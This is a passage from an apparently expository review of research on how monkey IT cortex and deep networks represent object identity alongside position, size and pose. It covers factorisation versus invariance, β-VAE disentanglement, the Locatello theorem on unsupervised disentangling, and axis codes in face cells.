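The group with better identity information also had better information about position, size and eccentricity, and showed no sign of a loss for rotation. If there were a simple trade-off between identity and everything else, the numbers in this table would be negative.

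The two-neuron example shows how this could happen. If training doubled both neurons' responses to the camel, the car and the shoe without increasing their random variability, the gaps between objects in A + B would double, and so would the gaps between left and right in A − B. Sörensen and colleagues do not show that training had this effect, but they suggest that learning one property of a scene can help with others, and that separating the trained objects from their backgrounds may have contributed.

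Some of the percentages make low scores look more impressive than they are. Dividing the gain for size by its relative change implies a correlation of roughly 0.27 in the untrained group and 0.40 in the trained group. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in size. The correlations for position were higher, roughly 0.5 to 0.55 before the gain.

For rotation, the same calculation gives correlations of only about 0.1 for two axes in the untrained group and close to zero for the third. The trained group may therefore have failed to improve because there was little linear information about rotation to strengthen. One possible reason is that rotation is hard to define consistently across objects. Sörensen and colleagues measured it from a standard view of each object, but the front of an apple is arbitrary, and a front-facing chair has little in common with a front-facing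 plane. A single linear readout may not work for all eight objects, much as Ding found with household objects in vision networks.

The position and size readouts don't settle that question for IT either. Sörensen and colleagues tested them on new images of the same eight objects, so IT could have coded size slightly differently for a car and a bear, as in the robot code, where a readout fails when applied to a new class.

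Trained IT was also far from collapsing each object to a point. For each recording site, Sörensen and colleagues calculated

S = (D − W)/(D + W),

where D is the average difference between the responses to two images of different objects, and W is the average for two images of the same object. The median was 0.048 in the trained group and 0.029 in the untrained group. They describe this as a 63% increase in selectivity, which is correct, but a score of 0.048 means that D was only about 10% larger than W. The response of a typical site varied almost as much between two images of a car as between a car and a dog.

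### Limits of comparing different monkeys

Sörensen and colleagues did not record the same animals before and after training, so the groups may have differed from the start. They say that with existing methods it is hard to keep recordings stable for long enough to track such changes within an animal. They therefore checked for other explanations. The trained group had the higher average identity score in posterior, central and anterior IT, but the difference was significant only in central IT, where they had the most sites. The group difference also remained when they used only the left hemisphere. A stricter test that accounted for variation between monkeys supported the difference for all three identity measures: site selectivity, clustering by object and linear decoding.

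The researchers also used unfamiliar objects to check whether the trained monkeys simply had better-placed electrodes, which should have made their IT better at separating those objects too. They compared one trained monkey with a new untrained one, using 55 sites from each and ten new objects. The trained monkey's advantage in d′ was 0.69 for the eight familiar objects and 0.18 for the new ones, and only the first difference was significant. But the estimate for new objects was imprecise, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.47. The check also measured only identity, so it does not show whether the gains in position and size were specific to the trained objects.

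The researchers' network simulations avoid comparing different individuals, because each network serves as its own control. They took 11 pretrained networks and trained them further on the monkeys' 800 training images, using only the object labels. Varying the training method and settings gave 660 versions, of which 208 matched the monkeys' accuracy. In each of these, they examined the layer that best predicted the responses of untrained IT, which was usually in the last third of the network but not at the end.

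In 59 of the 208 networks, that layer changed by about as much as IT on all three identity measures. These networks also came closest to the differences in IT for position, size and eccentricity, and like IT they changed little for rotation. The images of each object stayed about as spread out as before training. Networks that matched IT less well on identity gained less information about position and size. Training on labels can therefore improve the readout of non-identity attributes, but the amount of improvement depends on the network and the training.

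### Human brain imaging and convolutional networks

Brain scans show that object representations also become more invariant along the human ventral stream. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (2021) reports that invariance increased from lower to higher visual areas in people, but decreased from lower to higher layers in 14 convolutional networks. The same line of research found that brains and networks differed in how strongly they coded identity relative to non-identity features.

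The human result is compatible with the finding that position becomes easier to read in IT. Invariance here means that the code for identity still works after a change such as a shift in position. In the two-neuron example, A + B does this perfectly, while A − B still gives the position. Other brain-imaging studies have used activity in the object-selective areas of the human ventral stream to decode whether an object was on the left or right, or in the upper or lower half of the visual field.

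The result for networks is more surprising, since they recognise objects well. The paper suggests that they do so by brute force, assigning every view of an object to the same label without keeping the relationships among objects constant. For example, a network might represent a camel as more similar to a horse than to a shoe when they are on the right, but as more similar to the shoe when they are on the left. With enough training images from both sides, it could still name all three correctly. A readout trained only on objects on the right would then be unreliable for objects on the left.

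Lower invariance in this sense therefore suggests, if anything, that a network does not keep position in a useful form, because an orderly code has to change in the same way for every object when position changes. Brute force remains a conjecture, however, and brain scans are a coarse measure because each point combines the activity of a very large number of neurons.

### A second pathway for position and size

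A defender of the traditional account could reply that the brain represents position and size in the dorsal stream, a second route that runs from V1 through areas that process motion to the parietal cortex, near the top of the brain. Perry and Fallah describe evidence that this stream guides action. People with damage to the ventral stream can lose the ability to recognise objects but still open their hand to the right width and turn it to the right angle when they grasp one. Neurons in parietal areas involved in reaching and grasping also respond selectively to an object's orientation, shape and size.

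This evidence shows that an animal with a fully invariant ventral stream could still act on objects, which is consistent with the robot argument. But the reply depends on the ventral stream having dropped position and size, and the IT recordings show that it has not. Connections between the two streams might supply some of this information, but a second pathway is not needed to explain how position and size become easier to read in IT, because Hong and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a single chain of layers trained to categorise photographs.

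A division of labour is more plausible for pose. Hong and colleagues found that pose was more explicit in IT than in earlier areas, but a linear readout could recover little about rotation from the recordings of Sörensen and colleagues, with or without training. A monkey that needs an exact angle for its grip may therefore rely mainly on the dorsal stream.

It is also unclear how much the brain uses the position and size information in IT. A successful linear readout shows only that other neurons could use it. The match between IT and human judgements makes it more likely that the brain does use it, but both could depend on another part of the brain. A direct test would be to disturb activity in IT and see whether judgements of position and size get worse.

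Keeping identity and position in separate pathways would also create a problem when several objects are in view. If one pathway encodes a mug and an apple, and the other encodes one object on the left and one on the right, neither encodes which object is on which side. A population that codes both attributes together could avoid this problem, but the IT experiments described here used single-object images, so they do not show whether it does.

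## Whether the most brain-like networks discard pose and viewpoint

Recording from IT is slow, and most experiments change several attributes of an image at once, so it is hard to tell how the brain treats each one. Networks are easier to test because researchers can show them as many images as they need. Some also predict fairly well how IT neurons respond to an image. If the networks that predict best ignore pose, IT probably does too. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, used this reasoning to compare two ways a system can stop pose from interfering with recognition. It can respond only weakly to pose, or respond to pose along directions that identity doesn't use.

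### Scoring invariance and factorisation

To score how a system treats pose, Lindsey and Issa take images that differ only in pose and calculate how much the representation varies, adding up the variance of all its units. Part of this variance, a, lies along directions that other parameters also use, and the rest, b, lies outside them. The other parameters produce variance c. The two scores are

factorisation = 1 − a/(a + b),

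invariance = 1 − (a + b)/(a + b + c).

To find the directions that other parameters use, they average out pose for each scene, then take enough of the main directions of variation in these averages to cover 90% of the variance. Invariance in this sense is a matter of degree, and a score of 1 corresponds to exact invariance, F(g·x) = F(x).

Suppose a representation encodes two objects, each in two poses, as points with two coordinates. The object's identity determines whether the point lies 4 units left or right of the centre, which gives a variance of 16. The codes in the table differ only in how pose affects the point's position.

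| Effect of pose on the point | Factorisation | Invariance | Smallest gap between the two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units up or down | 1 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 2 units along a 45° diagonal | 0.5 | 0.80 | 5.9 |
| 2 units left or right | 0 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1 unit up or down | 1 | 0.94 | 8 |

The first three codes are equally invariant, because pose moves the point equally far in each. But when pose moves the point left or right, the four images lie on one line at −6, −2, 2 and 6. A readout can still tell the objects apart, though with half the margin for noise, and the best weighted sum accounts for only 20% of the variation in pose. The last code scores well on both measures, so doing well on one doesn't require doing badly on the other.

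Overlapping directions matter most when there are few examples to learn from. Lindsey and Issa simulated noisy data with ten two-valued features and trained linear classifiers to read two of them. The more the directions of those two features overlapped, the worse the classifiers did when trained on only a handful of examples, but the difference disappeared with many examples.

A high factorisation score doesn't guarantee that different objects share a code for pose. Lindsey and Issa state that their measure doesn't require the directions for pose to be parallel across objects. The robot code that puts arm length in a different place for each class scores 0.94 for factorisation of arm length, yet a probe trained on one class fails completely on the other. The measure is therefore evidence about whether pose and identity interfere, but not about the last of the four questions.

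### From V4 to IT

Lindsey and Issa applied both measures to existing recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT. The monkeys had seen 64 objects, with pose and background varied independently of identity. Factorisation and invariance both rose from V4 to IT. Factorisation in both areas was also higher than in a control with shuffled object labels, which accounted for the number of dimensions in the responses.

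The rise in invariance is compatible with Hong and colleagues' finding that position, size and pose are easier to read in IT than in V4, because invariance here is relative. Non-identity attributes account for a smaller share of the response in IT, but what remains of them overlaps less with identity. Invariance was higher still when Lindsey and Issa looked only at the directions that carry most of the information about identity.

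They then altered the data to find out how much the angles matter. Each recorded response x is the average response to its object, m, plus a deviation, x − m, that depends on pose and background. They replaced x with

Wm + (x − m),

where W is a rotation. It turns the direction along which the objects' averages differ most into the direction along which images of the same object differ most, then does the same for the next pair of directions, and so on. In the two-number example, this would change the first code into the third. The averages stay equally far apart and the deviations don't change at all, so invariance is the same as before. Only factorisation falls.

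A linear readout was much worse at identifying the objects after the rotation, in both V4 and IT. The paper shows the drop in a bar chart without printed values, against a chance level of 1 in 64, or 1.6%. Two populations with identical invariance can therefore differ greatly in how well they support recognition. But W produces nearly the worst possible alignment, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much a modest loss of factorisation would impair recognition. The test shows that if a population responds to pose, the direction of that response matters. It doesn't show that recognition benefits from keeping pose, because a population that didn't respond to pose at all would have no deviations due to pose for the rotation to line up with identity.

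### Which networks match the brain

Lindsey and Issa compared networks on four parameters: background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. They started with 100 scenes, each with an object pasted onto a natural background, and made ten versions of every scene for each parameter, 4,000 images in all. They used these images to score networks trained with labels, with contrastive learning, or on other tasks such as colouring grey pictures.

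They then measured how well each network matched 12 datasets, six from monkeys and six from people. Four datasets came from V4, four from IT or the corresponding human areas, and four from behaviour. For the brain data, they predicted the response of each neuron, or each small block of tissue in a human brain scan, from a weighted sum of the network's responses. For behaviour, they compared the errors that networks and subjects made when recognising objects. Finally, they calculated how closely each factorisation or invariance score correlated with the quality of the match across networks.

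Networks that factorised any of the four parameters more strongly tended to match the brain and behaviour better. Networks more invariant to background and lighting also tended to match better, but greater invariance to pose and viewpoint came with no improvement or a worse match. Trained networks factorised all four parameters more than an untrained ResNet-50 did, and were usually more invariant to background and lighting but less invariant to pose and viewpoint.

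The pattern also held in natural films. Lindsey and Issa compared frames a fifth of a second apart. They used films from a camera carried through a city to approximate changes of viewpoint, and films from a nearly still camera to approximate changes of pose. Networks matched the brain better if they separated these quick changes from the other differences between frames, but not if they merely responded less to them.

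This difference matters because the argument against invariant codes depends on whether anyone can know in advance what is safe to discard. If IT plays down lighting and background but keeps pose and viewpoint, evolution and experience may have shaped it to play down attributes that are rarely useful in this part of the brain. Bengio and colleagues allowed for this when they advised discarding as little as is practical, and Anselmi and colleagues' case for invariance would apply to lighting and background.

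This reading calls for caution for several reasons. The "lighting" changes were shifts in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, the same colour jitter that engineers use in contrastive training, so they also changed the apparent colour of the objects. Some of the experiments on people and monkeys used greyscale pictures, which can't show whether the brain keeps hue. The "pose" changes combined rotation with changes of position and size. Since Sörensen and colleagues could read position and size from IT much better than rotation, rotation may have contributed little to the pose result. The "viewpoint" changes were crops, which don't show a new side of an object.

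The invariance scores also depend on each other, because they are all calculated from the same total variance. Suppose background accounts for 6 units of variance, lighting for 2 and pose for 2. The invariance score for pose is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. If a network halves the variance due to background to 3 and changes nothing else, the score for pose falls to 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, although its response to pose hasn't changed. So if ignoring the background improves the match to the brain, invariance to pose could look harmful purely because of how the score is calculated. Factorisation doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on where the variance due to pose lies.

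### Recognition accuracy, dimensionality and linear fits

Among current networks, accuracy at recognising objects is a poor guide to the match with IT, which counts against the explanation that networks that factorise well match IT better only because they recognise objects better. The title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reflects this pattern. The table gives Lindsey and Issa's correlations between the predicted and actual match for each network. They predicted the match from recognition accuracy alone, or from accuracy and pose factorisation together. The last two columns measure the match differently, by whether the network and the brain treat the same pairs of images as similar.

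| Brain data | Neural responses: accuracy alone | Neural responses: with pose factorisation | Similarity of images: accuracy alone | Similarity of images: with pose factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey IT, multi-neuron sites | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Monkey IT, single neurons | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Human scans, first set | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Human scans, second set | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

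Adding a second predictor usually improves a fit even if the predictor is worthless, so they fitted the combination on 80% of the networks and tested it on the other 20%. Factorisation still helped across 100 random splits.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that predicting neurons from weighted sums can't detect factorisation. In the 45° two-number code, for example, subtracting the second number from the first removes the effect of pose and leaves the object. A weighted sum can make that subtraction, so with unlimited data it would predict a neuron equally well from the 45° code or the right-angled one. Comparing the similarity of images doesn't allow the numbers to be recombined in this way. Lindsey and Issa agreed and added the similarity results, which support their case more convincingly than the neural predictions do.

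Another reviewer suggested that dimensionality could explain the result. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so a network whose responses spread over more dimensions tends to factorise more. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner had already found that such networks predict the brain better. Lindsey and Issa found that adding dimensionality to recognition accuracy only slightly improved predictions of the match to V4 and IT, while adding factorisation clearly improved them. They accept that dimensionality may account for some of factorisation's effect.

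A reviewer also found the comparison with invariance unsurprising, because neuroscientists already knew that IT responds to pose, and a network that has lost pose information can't predict those responses. This criticism is fair for the pose result, but it doesn't explain why invariance to background and lighting went with a better match.

All of this evidence is correlational, and it comes from a fairly small library of networks, most of which share one architecture. The results held among the ResNet-50 networks alone, but Lindsey and Issa had too few networks to analyse each kind of training separately. Factorisation could be a by-product of some other quality that makes a network resemble the brain.

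### Training networks to keep more

A stronger test is to change how much a network preserves and see whether its match to the brain changes. Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT*, came close to this. Their program takes two different photographs and applies the same pair of random alterations, A and B, to both. To the usual contrastive loss, L_same code, they add a second, L_same change, which rewards the network if the code changes from A to B in the same way for both photographs. The total is

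(1 − λ) · L_same code + λ · L_same change,

where λ sets the weight of the second loss. Unlike SIE and AugSelf, the method never tells the network which alteration it made.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks with three different contrastive methods and seven values of λ from 0 to 0.5. Raising λ made the alterations easier to read with a linear probe. It also moved their effects further from the directions that distinguish photographs, and separated the effects of cropping from those of recolouring, although the loss had no term for either. Over a fairly wide range of λ, the networks predicted four sets of IT recordings better than those trained for invariance alone. The best one ranked tenth for IT among about 250 models on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares networks with neural recordings.

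Because Yerxa and colleagues kept the architecture and photographs the same, differences between networks can't explain the improvement, as they might in Lindsey and Issa's analysis. The new loss increased factorisation, but it also made alterations more readable and their effects more alike across photographs, so it is still unclear which change was responsible. Recognition became much worse when λ went above 0.5. The alterations were crops, flips, blurs and colour changes, so the experiment didn't test whether keeping information about an object's rotation in depth would help.

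The best evidence on rotation suggests the opposite. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, recorded from a monkey's IT cortex while it viewed 20 objects, each from 50 directions spread over a sphere. For each object, they searched for a three-dimensional projection of the neural responses that would rotate in the same way as the camera when the camera moved around the object. The projections they found matched the camera's rotation better than ones fitted to shuffled views, but no better than projections from a late layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and worse than projections from the raw pixels.

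They also tested whether a linear readout could find the viewing direction in seven image-recognition networks. The readout worked for most of the networks when it had trained on other views of the same objects. It failed for all seven when it had not trained on any view of the object, as it did across Ding's household objects.

Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that IT is unlikely to be the basis for judging how objects are rotated. They recorded only 29 neurons in one monkey, so they could easily have missed a code spread over a larger population. Their result is also compatible with high factorisation, since the effects of rotation can be separate from those of identity without forming an orderly sphere. But a code without that order would be awkward to use for comparing the poses of two different objects.

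### Networks trained on position instead of category

Networks trained to categorise photographs predict IT responses better than other models, which for a decade has encouraged the view that the ventral stream is for categorising. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, tested this view by changing the training task. They rendered images with a 3D graphics engine, so they knew each object's position and pose as well as its category, and trained convolutional networks to estimate different combinations of these.

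Networks trained to estimate just a few spatial properties matched recordings from the ventral stream about as well as networks trained on hundreds of categories. The internal representations of the two groups were also very similar, especially in the early and middle layers. Xie and colleagues trace part of this similarity to the training images. A network trained to locate objects is shown many kinds of object in many poses, and it learns something about their categories even though its training doesn't reward this. Likewise, a network trained on categories learns something about spatial properties, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that position was easiest to read from the last hidden layer of such a network.

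A good match can't show that the ventral stream exists to categorise objects, because the same evidence supports the view that it exists to locate them. It may do both, or neither may be its main purpose. However, the spatially trained networks matched recognition behaviour much less well than those trained to categorise, and results were mixed on IT recordings that are not public. Xie and colleagues call for more precise ways of comparing models with brains.

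Later studies suggest why the usual comparisons are so insensitive. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* describes a small set of dimensions shared by networks with different designs and training tasks. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of the most widely shared ones barely changed its similarity to human brain scans. If information about pose lies almost entirely outside those dimensions, a network could gain or lose it with little effect on its similarity score.

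Standard measures also fail to distinguish parts of the brain with different functions. By these measures, networks trained to recognise objects fit the dorsal stream about as well as the ventral stream, even though the dorsal stream mainly guides action. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) broke scans from four people into components that each respond to only a few images, and compared these with the components of networks. The networks' components matched the ventral stream much better than the other pathways. The standard measures missed this difference because they don't depend on which particular directions carry the information. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues make a related criticism in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), using the pattern of matches across brain regions to show the limits of models derived from a single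 goal.

Even a perfect measure of how closely a network matches the brain would only indirectly test the argument about robots and their arms. Lindsey and Issa's four behavioural datasets all record how well monkeys and people recognise objects. On these datasets, networks that keep pose separate from identity make more human-like mistakes about what an object is, but the tasks never required anyone to report which way an object was facing or to group objects by pose.

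## Disentangled networks, face cells and learning new tasks

The axis code in the robot drawing keeps the information about arm shape and gives it a separate direction. Other tasks become impossible only when the information is lost, so the proof applies neither to this code nor to one that mixes class and arm shape together. A separate axis might still have benefits, such as letting a system learn a new task from fewer examples or perform it on objects it has never seen. Researchers have looked for these benefits in networks trained to disentangle properties, and for axis codes in the IT cortex cells that respond to faces.

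### How a β-VAE separates attributes

*Beta-VAE* (Higgins and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known network of this kind. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns by compressing images and redrawing them, and needs no labels. A training step has four parts:

1. The encoder turns an image x into two numbers for each of a few units, a mean μ and a spread σ.
2. The program sets each unit to z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve.
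3. The decoder redraws the image from the values of z.
4. The program adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the redrawn image is closer to the original. The second, a penalty on information, measures how far q, the distribution of each unit's values for this image, is from p, a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one unit, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

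A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has no penalty, but its value is pure noise. For it to carry information, its mean has to shift or its spread has to narrow. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2, for example, the penalty is 2.25. In an ordinary VAE, where β is 1, this is worthwhile if it raises the first term by more than 2.25. If β is 4, the gain has to exceed 9.

This explains why a high β leads to a compact code, but not why each unit should encode a single attribute, such as size or position. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest two reasons. Because of the noise, the decoder sometimes confuses images with neighbouring codes, which causes the least error if those images are similar. Attributes also differ in how much they affect the redrawn image, so the network does best to encode some more precisely than others. However, it can set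 the noise only for individual units. If two units each mixed position and size equally, the noise in both attributes would be the average of the two units' noise, so position could not be more precise than size. Giving each attribute its own unit lets the network set their precision separately.

On this account, nothing would stop the network from mixing two attributes that matter equally, such as horizontal and vertical position.

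Burgess and colleagues trained networks on pictures of a blob at different places on a black background. An ordinary VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four units, while a network with β set to 150 used two. In another test, they gave a simplified network the true attributes of small white shapes and gradually raised how much information it could pass to the decoder. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the redrawn images showed only the shape's position. Its size appeared at 7.3 nats, the kind of shape at 15.4, and its rotation at 23.8. Position came first because drawing a shape in the wrong place gets most of its pixels wrong.

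A high β can therefore separate some attributes while erasing others. In this example, the network would lose rotation first, and no readout could then recover it. Burgess and colleagues proposed starting with a tight limit on information and relaxing it during training, so that the network could add attributes without mixing up those it had already separated.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

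Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data from unlabelled images alone. Let z be a list of two or more independent attributes. The theorem states that there are infinitely many reversible maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet every number in f(z) depends on every attribute:

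∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

Mugs that vary in size and hue illustrate the problem. Suppose that size s and hue c are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define

u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

Like s and c, u and v are independent and follow standard bell curves. One program could draw mugs from s and c. Another could start with u and v, convert them to s and c, and draw the same mugs equally often. Someone who sees only the pictures cannot tell which program made them. A code with one unit for s and another for c is disentangled if the first program is the true one and entangled if the second is. The theorem covers other distributions too, because each attribute can be stretched into a bell curve before the rotation and converted back afterwards.

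Treating size and hue as more natural than u and v is an assumption about the world that has to come from somewhere other than the pictures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that a model may learn the right solution in practice if its built-in biases suit the data. Labels can also determine which pair is right, as can the records of each transformation that SIE and AugSelf use.

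The theorem shows that unlabelled data cannot determine which attributes should have their own axes. It does not limit how much information a network can keep. The codes (s, c) and (u, v) contain the same information, and a linear probe trained with labels can read size from either.

Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 networks, using six disentangling methods on seven sets of images, with six settings and 50 random starting points for each method. The setting and the starting point mattered more than the method. The researchers could not reliably pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels, and found no evidence that disentangled networks needed fewer examples to learn a later task.

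### Face cells that respond along an axis

If the brain uses axis codes, it must have found suitable axes. The best-known evidence comes from face patches, small regions of IT cortex where most cells respond more to faces than to other objects. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded 205 of these cells in two monkeys. They described each of 200 face photographs with 50 numbers, 25 for shape (such as the width of the face) and 25 for appearance after warping every face to the same shape. They then generated 2,000 new faces from random values of these numbers.

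The axis model predicts a cell's response r from a face's list of features f:

r = c · f + c₀,

where c is the cell's preferred axis and c₀ is a constant. Changing a face at right angles to c should make no difference. An exemplar cell, by contrast, responds most to one particular face and less to any face that differs from it.

Suppose faces vary in only two features, f₁ and f₂. An axis cell that fires 20 + 10f₁ times a second fires 30 times a second for both the face (1, 0) and the face (1, 3), although the two look quite different. An exemplar cell that fires 30 times a second for its preferred face, (1, 0), and loses 5 spikes a second for each unit of distance from it fires 15 times a second for (1, 3).

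Cells in AM, the last patch in the face-processing chain, behaved like the axis cell. Their responses barely changed as faces varied at right angles to their preferred axes, whereas simulated exemplar cells showed a clear peak. Even cells that responded to only a few faces, which had looked like detectors for particular individuals, had nearly flat responses in these directions. For 22 cells, Chang and Tsao worked out each cell's preferred axis during the recording session, generated faces for that cell, and confirmed that very different faces produced nearly the same response.

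For 32 cells, the axis model, with an added curve to allow for uneven responses along the axis, accounted for 57% of the variance in responses to new faces, and the exemplar model accounted for 42%. Random variability between repeated presentations limited any model to about 72%. A linear readout of all 205 cells could pick the right face out of 40 about three-quarters of the time.

The result supports axis coding, but it is weaker evidence on whether IT keeps non-identity attributes. The faces were frontal, and most of the 50 numbers describe how one person's face differs from another's. Chang and Tsao note that turning the head slightly would mainly change the shape numbers, and AM cells responded more to appearance than to shape. On average, a cell responded significantly to about six of the 50 numbers, so the population code is linear but not disentangled in the strict sense, which would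 require each cell to encode a single attribute. DiCarlo and Cox's simulation showed that a population of exemplar cells with graded responses would also have kept the information.

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the claim that the study explained face recognition. They object that the study never established what result would count as failure. A 50-number description of round fruits, for example, might have decoded the cells' responses equally well. They also doubt that monkeys recognise individuals mainly by their faces, and cite an experiment in which removing the cortex that contains most face cells barely affected monkeys' recognition of individual faces.

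Their first objection applies more strongly to the decoding results than to the test at right angles to the preferred axis, which exemplar cells would have failed. The second objection matters more for the robot argument, because a linear readout can succeed even if the brain never uses the information.

Other recordings make it less clear what the axes represent. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes an experiment that swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of monkeys. Cells in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mainly to local features and very little to combinations of them, whereas changing one of Chang and Tsao's 50 numbers usually altered several parts of the face at once.

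The axes also change within a fraction of a second. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described all the pictures with the same 60 features from the image-recognition network AlexNet and fitted two axes to each face cell, one from its responses to faces and one from its responses to objects. Averaged over the response, the two axes were almost unrelated, though they should have matched if the cell used one axis for everything. The axis for faces also could not predict responses to objects.

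The timing explains part of the mismatch. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells' axis for faces pointed the same way as their axis for objects, which helps to detect that a face is present. Then, in 62% of cells in ML, an earlier face patch, the axis for faces reversed along the main features. The cells also became sensitive to finer details that distinguish one face from another. The change took less than 20 milliseconds and didn't happen for other objects.

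This bears on the last of the four questions, whether an attribute has the same direction for different objects. In face cells, it often doesn't. A readout that learned from other objects how a feature affects these cells would probably misread that feature in a face after the switch.

### Matching single cells to single units

Chang and Tsao's 50 numbers depended on landmarks marked by hand. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked whether a β-VAE could learn suitable axes from the pictures alone. They used existing recordings of 159 AM cells from two monkeys that had viewed 2,100 face photographs. They trained the networks on mirror images of nearly the same set.

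They predicted each cell's responses from a weighted sum of the network's units, using a method that favours small weights. The alignment score is high if one unit has most of the weight and low if the weight is spread evenly. Ordinary measures of fit don't distinguish these cases, because a weighted sum can undo any mixing of the units.

The β-VAEs had higher alignment scores than every alternative, including VGG (a standard network trained with labels), a classifier with the same encoder as the β-VAE, ordinary autoencoders and the hand-built face description. Mixing the cells' responses lowered the β-VAEs' scores sharply, so the networks matched individual cells and not only the population. Among 400 β-VAEs with different values of β, those that disentangled the faces better also matched the cells better, with a correlation of 0.96. The disentanglement score needed no labels, which partly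 answers Locatello and colleagues' objection that nobody could identify good networks without them.

Higgins and colleagues then predicted each of a β-VAE's active units from its best-matching cell and passed the predictions to its decoder. With 12 cells, the decoder redrew recognisable versions of faces the network had not seen in training. An ordinary autoencoder and an ordinary VAE, the closest alternatives, needed 30 and 27 cells respectively and redrew the faces no better.

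But a high alignment score means only that one unit predicts a cell much better than the other units do, and that prediction can still be poor. Only about 10% of the cells had a single β-VAE unit that accounted for more than half as much variance as all 50 numbers in the hand-built description. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their networks found too few attributes to describe faces fully and contained less information than most of the alternatives. This is the trade-off that Burgess and colleagues described.

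The units were also less interpretable than labels such as "age" or "smile" suggest. When 300 people labelled each of 11 units from 17 options, an average of 32% chose the most common answer, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across units.

The photographs were grey, frontal and evenly lit, and excluded strong expressions. The experiment could therefore show that cells and units divide up the differences between faces in similar ways, but not that IT has a separate axis for pose or lighting. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, used a disentangling network whose dimensions included face rotation and lighting. Those dimensions predicted human brain scans well, though a scan cannot show what individual cells do.

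Evidence for axes outside the face patches is older but more limited. The 2022 review by Higgins and colleagues describes 2005 recordings by Greet Kayaert and colleagues, in which many IT neurons responded steadily more, or steadily less, as simple shapes became more curved, tapered or elongated. Each neuron responded strongly to changes in one of these properties and much less to changes in the others. More recently, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reported that the responses of neurons in visual cortex change gradually between the images that excite them most and least. It is still unknown whether neurons in V4 share a small set of axes, as face cells seem to.

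### What a separate axis adds to the information

Neuroscientists often use cross-condition generalisation to test for a shared axis. They train a readout under some conditions and test it under others, as with the robot code that put arm length in a different place for each class.

Four objects, a red mug, a blue mug, a red bowl and a blue bowl, are enough to separate the benefit of keeping colour from the benefit of giving it its own axis. The table compares four codes for these objects. The first is a single number that distinguishes mugs from bowls. The second has a unit for each of the four objects, which is 1 for that object and 0 for the others. The third has one number for mug or bowl and another for colour. The fourth adds a number to the third code, which is 0.2 for the red mug and the blue bowl and 0 for the other two.

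| Code | Colour readout trained on all four | Colour readout trained on mugs, tested on bowls | Ways of sorting into two pairs that a linear readout can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 50% | 50% | 1 of 3 |
| One unit per combination | 100% | 50% | 3 of 3 |
| Object and colour | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 |
| Object, colour and a small extra number | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |

Suppose a network has one unit for each of four objects: a red mug, a blue mug, a red bowl and a blue bowl. This code preserves all the information about colour and shape, and a linear readout trained on all four objects identifies their colours without error. But a readout trained only on the mugs learns nothing about the two bowl units, so it gives the same answer for both bowls. If the network has a separate axis for colour, a readout trained on the mugs also works on the bowls.

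The code with separate axes does not allow the third way of sorting the objects, which puts red mugs and blue bowls together, because no weighted sum of object and colour can produce that grouping. The code with one unit per combination makes it easy. The last code allows all three groupings and still generalises from mugs to bowls, because its extra number is large enough for a readout to use but too small to disrupt the generalisation. Neuroscientists call the range of groupings that a linear readout can make from a code its shattering dimensionality.

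If a representation encodes colour but not on its own axis, a system can still learn to sort by colour, but it may need examples of every kind of object. A separate axis should therefore matter most when there are few examples or when some combinations of colour and object are missing.

### Tests with new tasks, combinations and values

In 2019, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and colleagues published the clearest early evidence for disentangling. They took 360 networks trained to disentangle and used their representations to train 3,600 other networks on puzzles like Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of pictures and choose the missing picture. Networks that started from more disentangled representations learned faster and from fewer examples.

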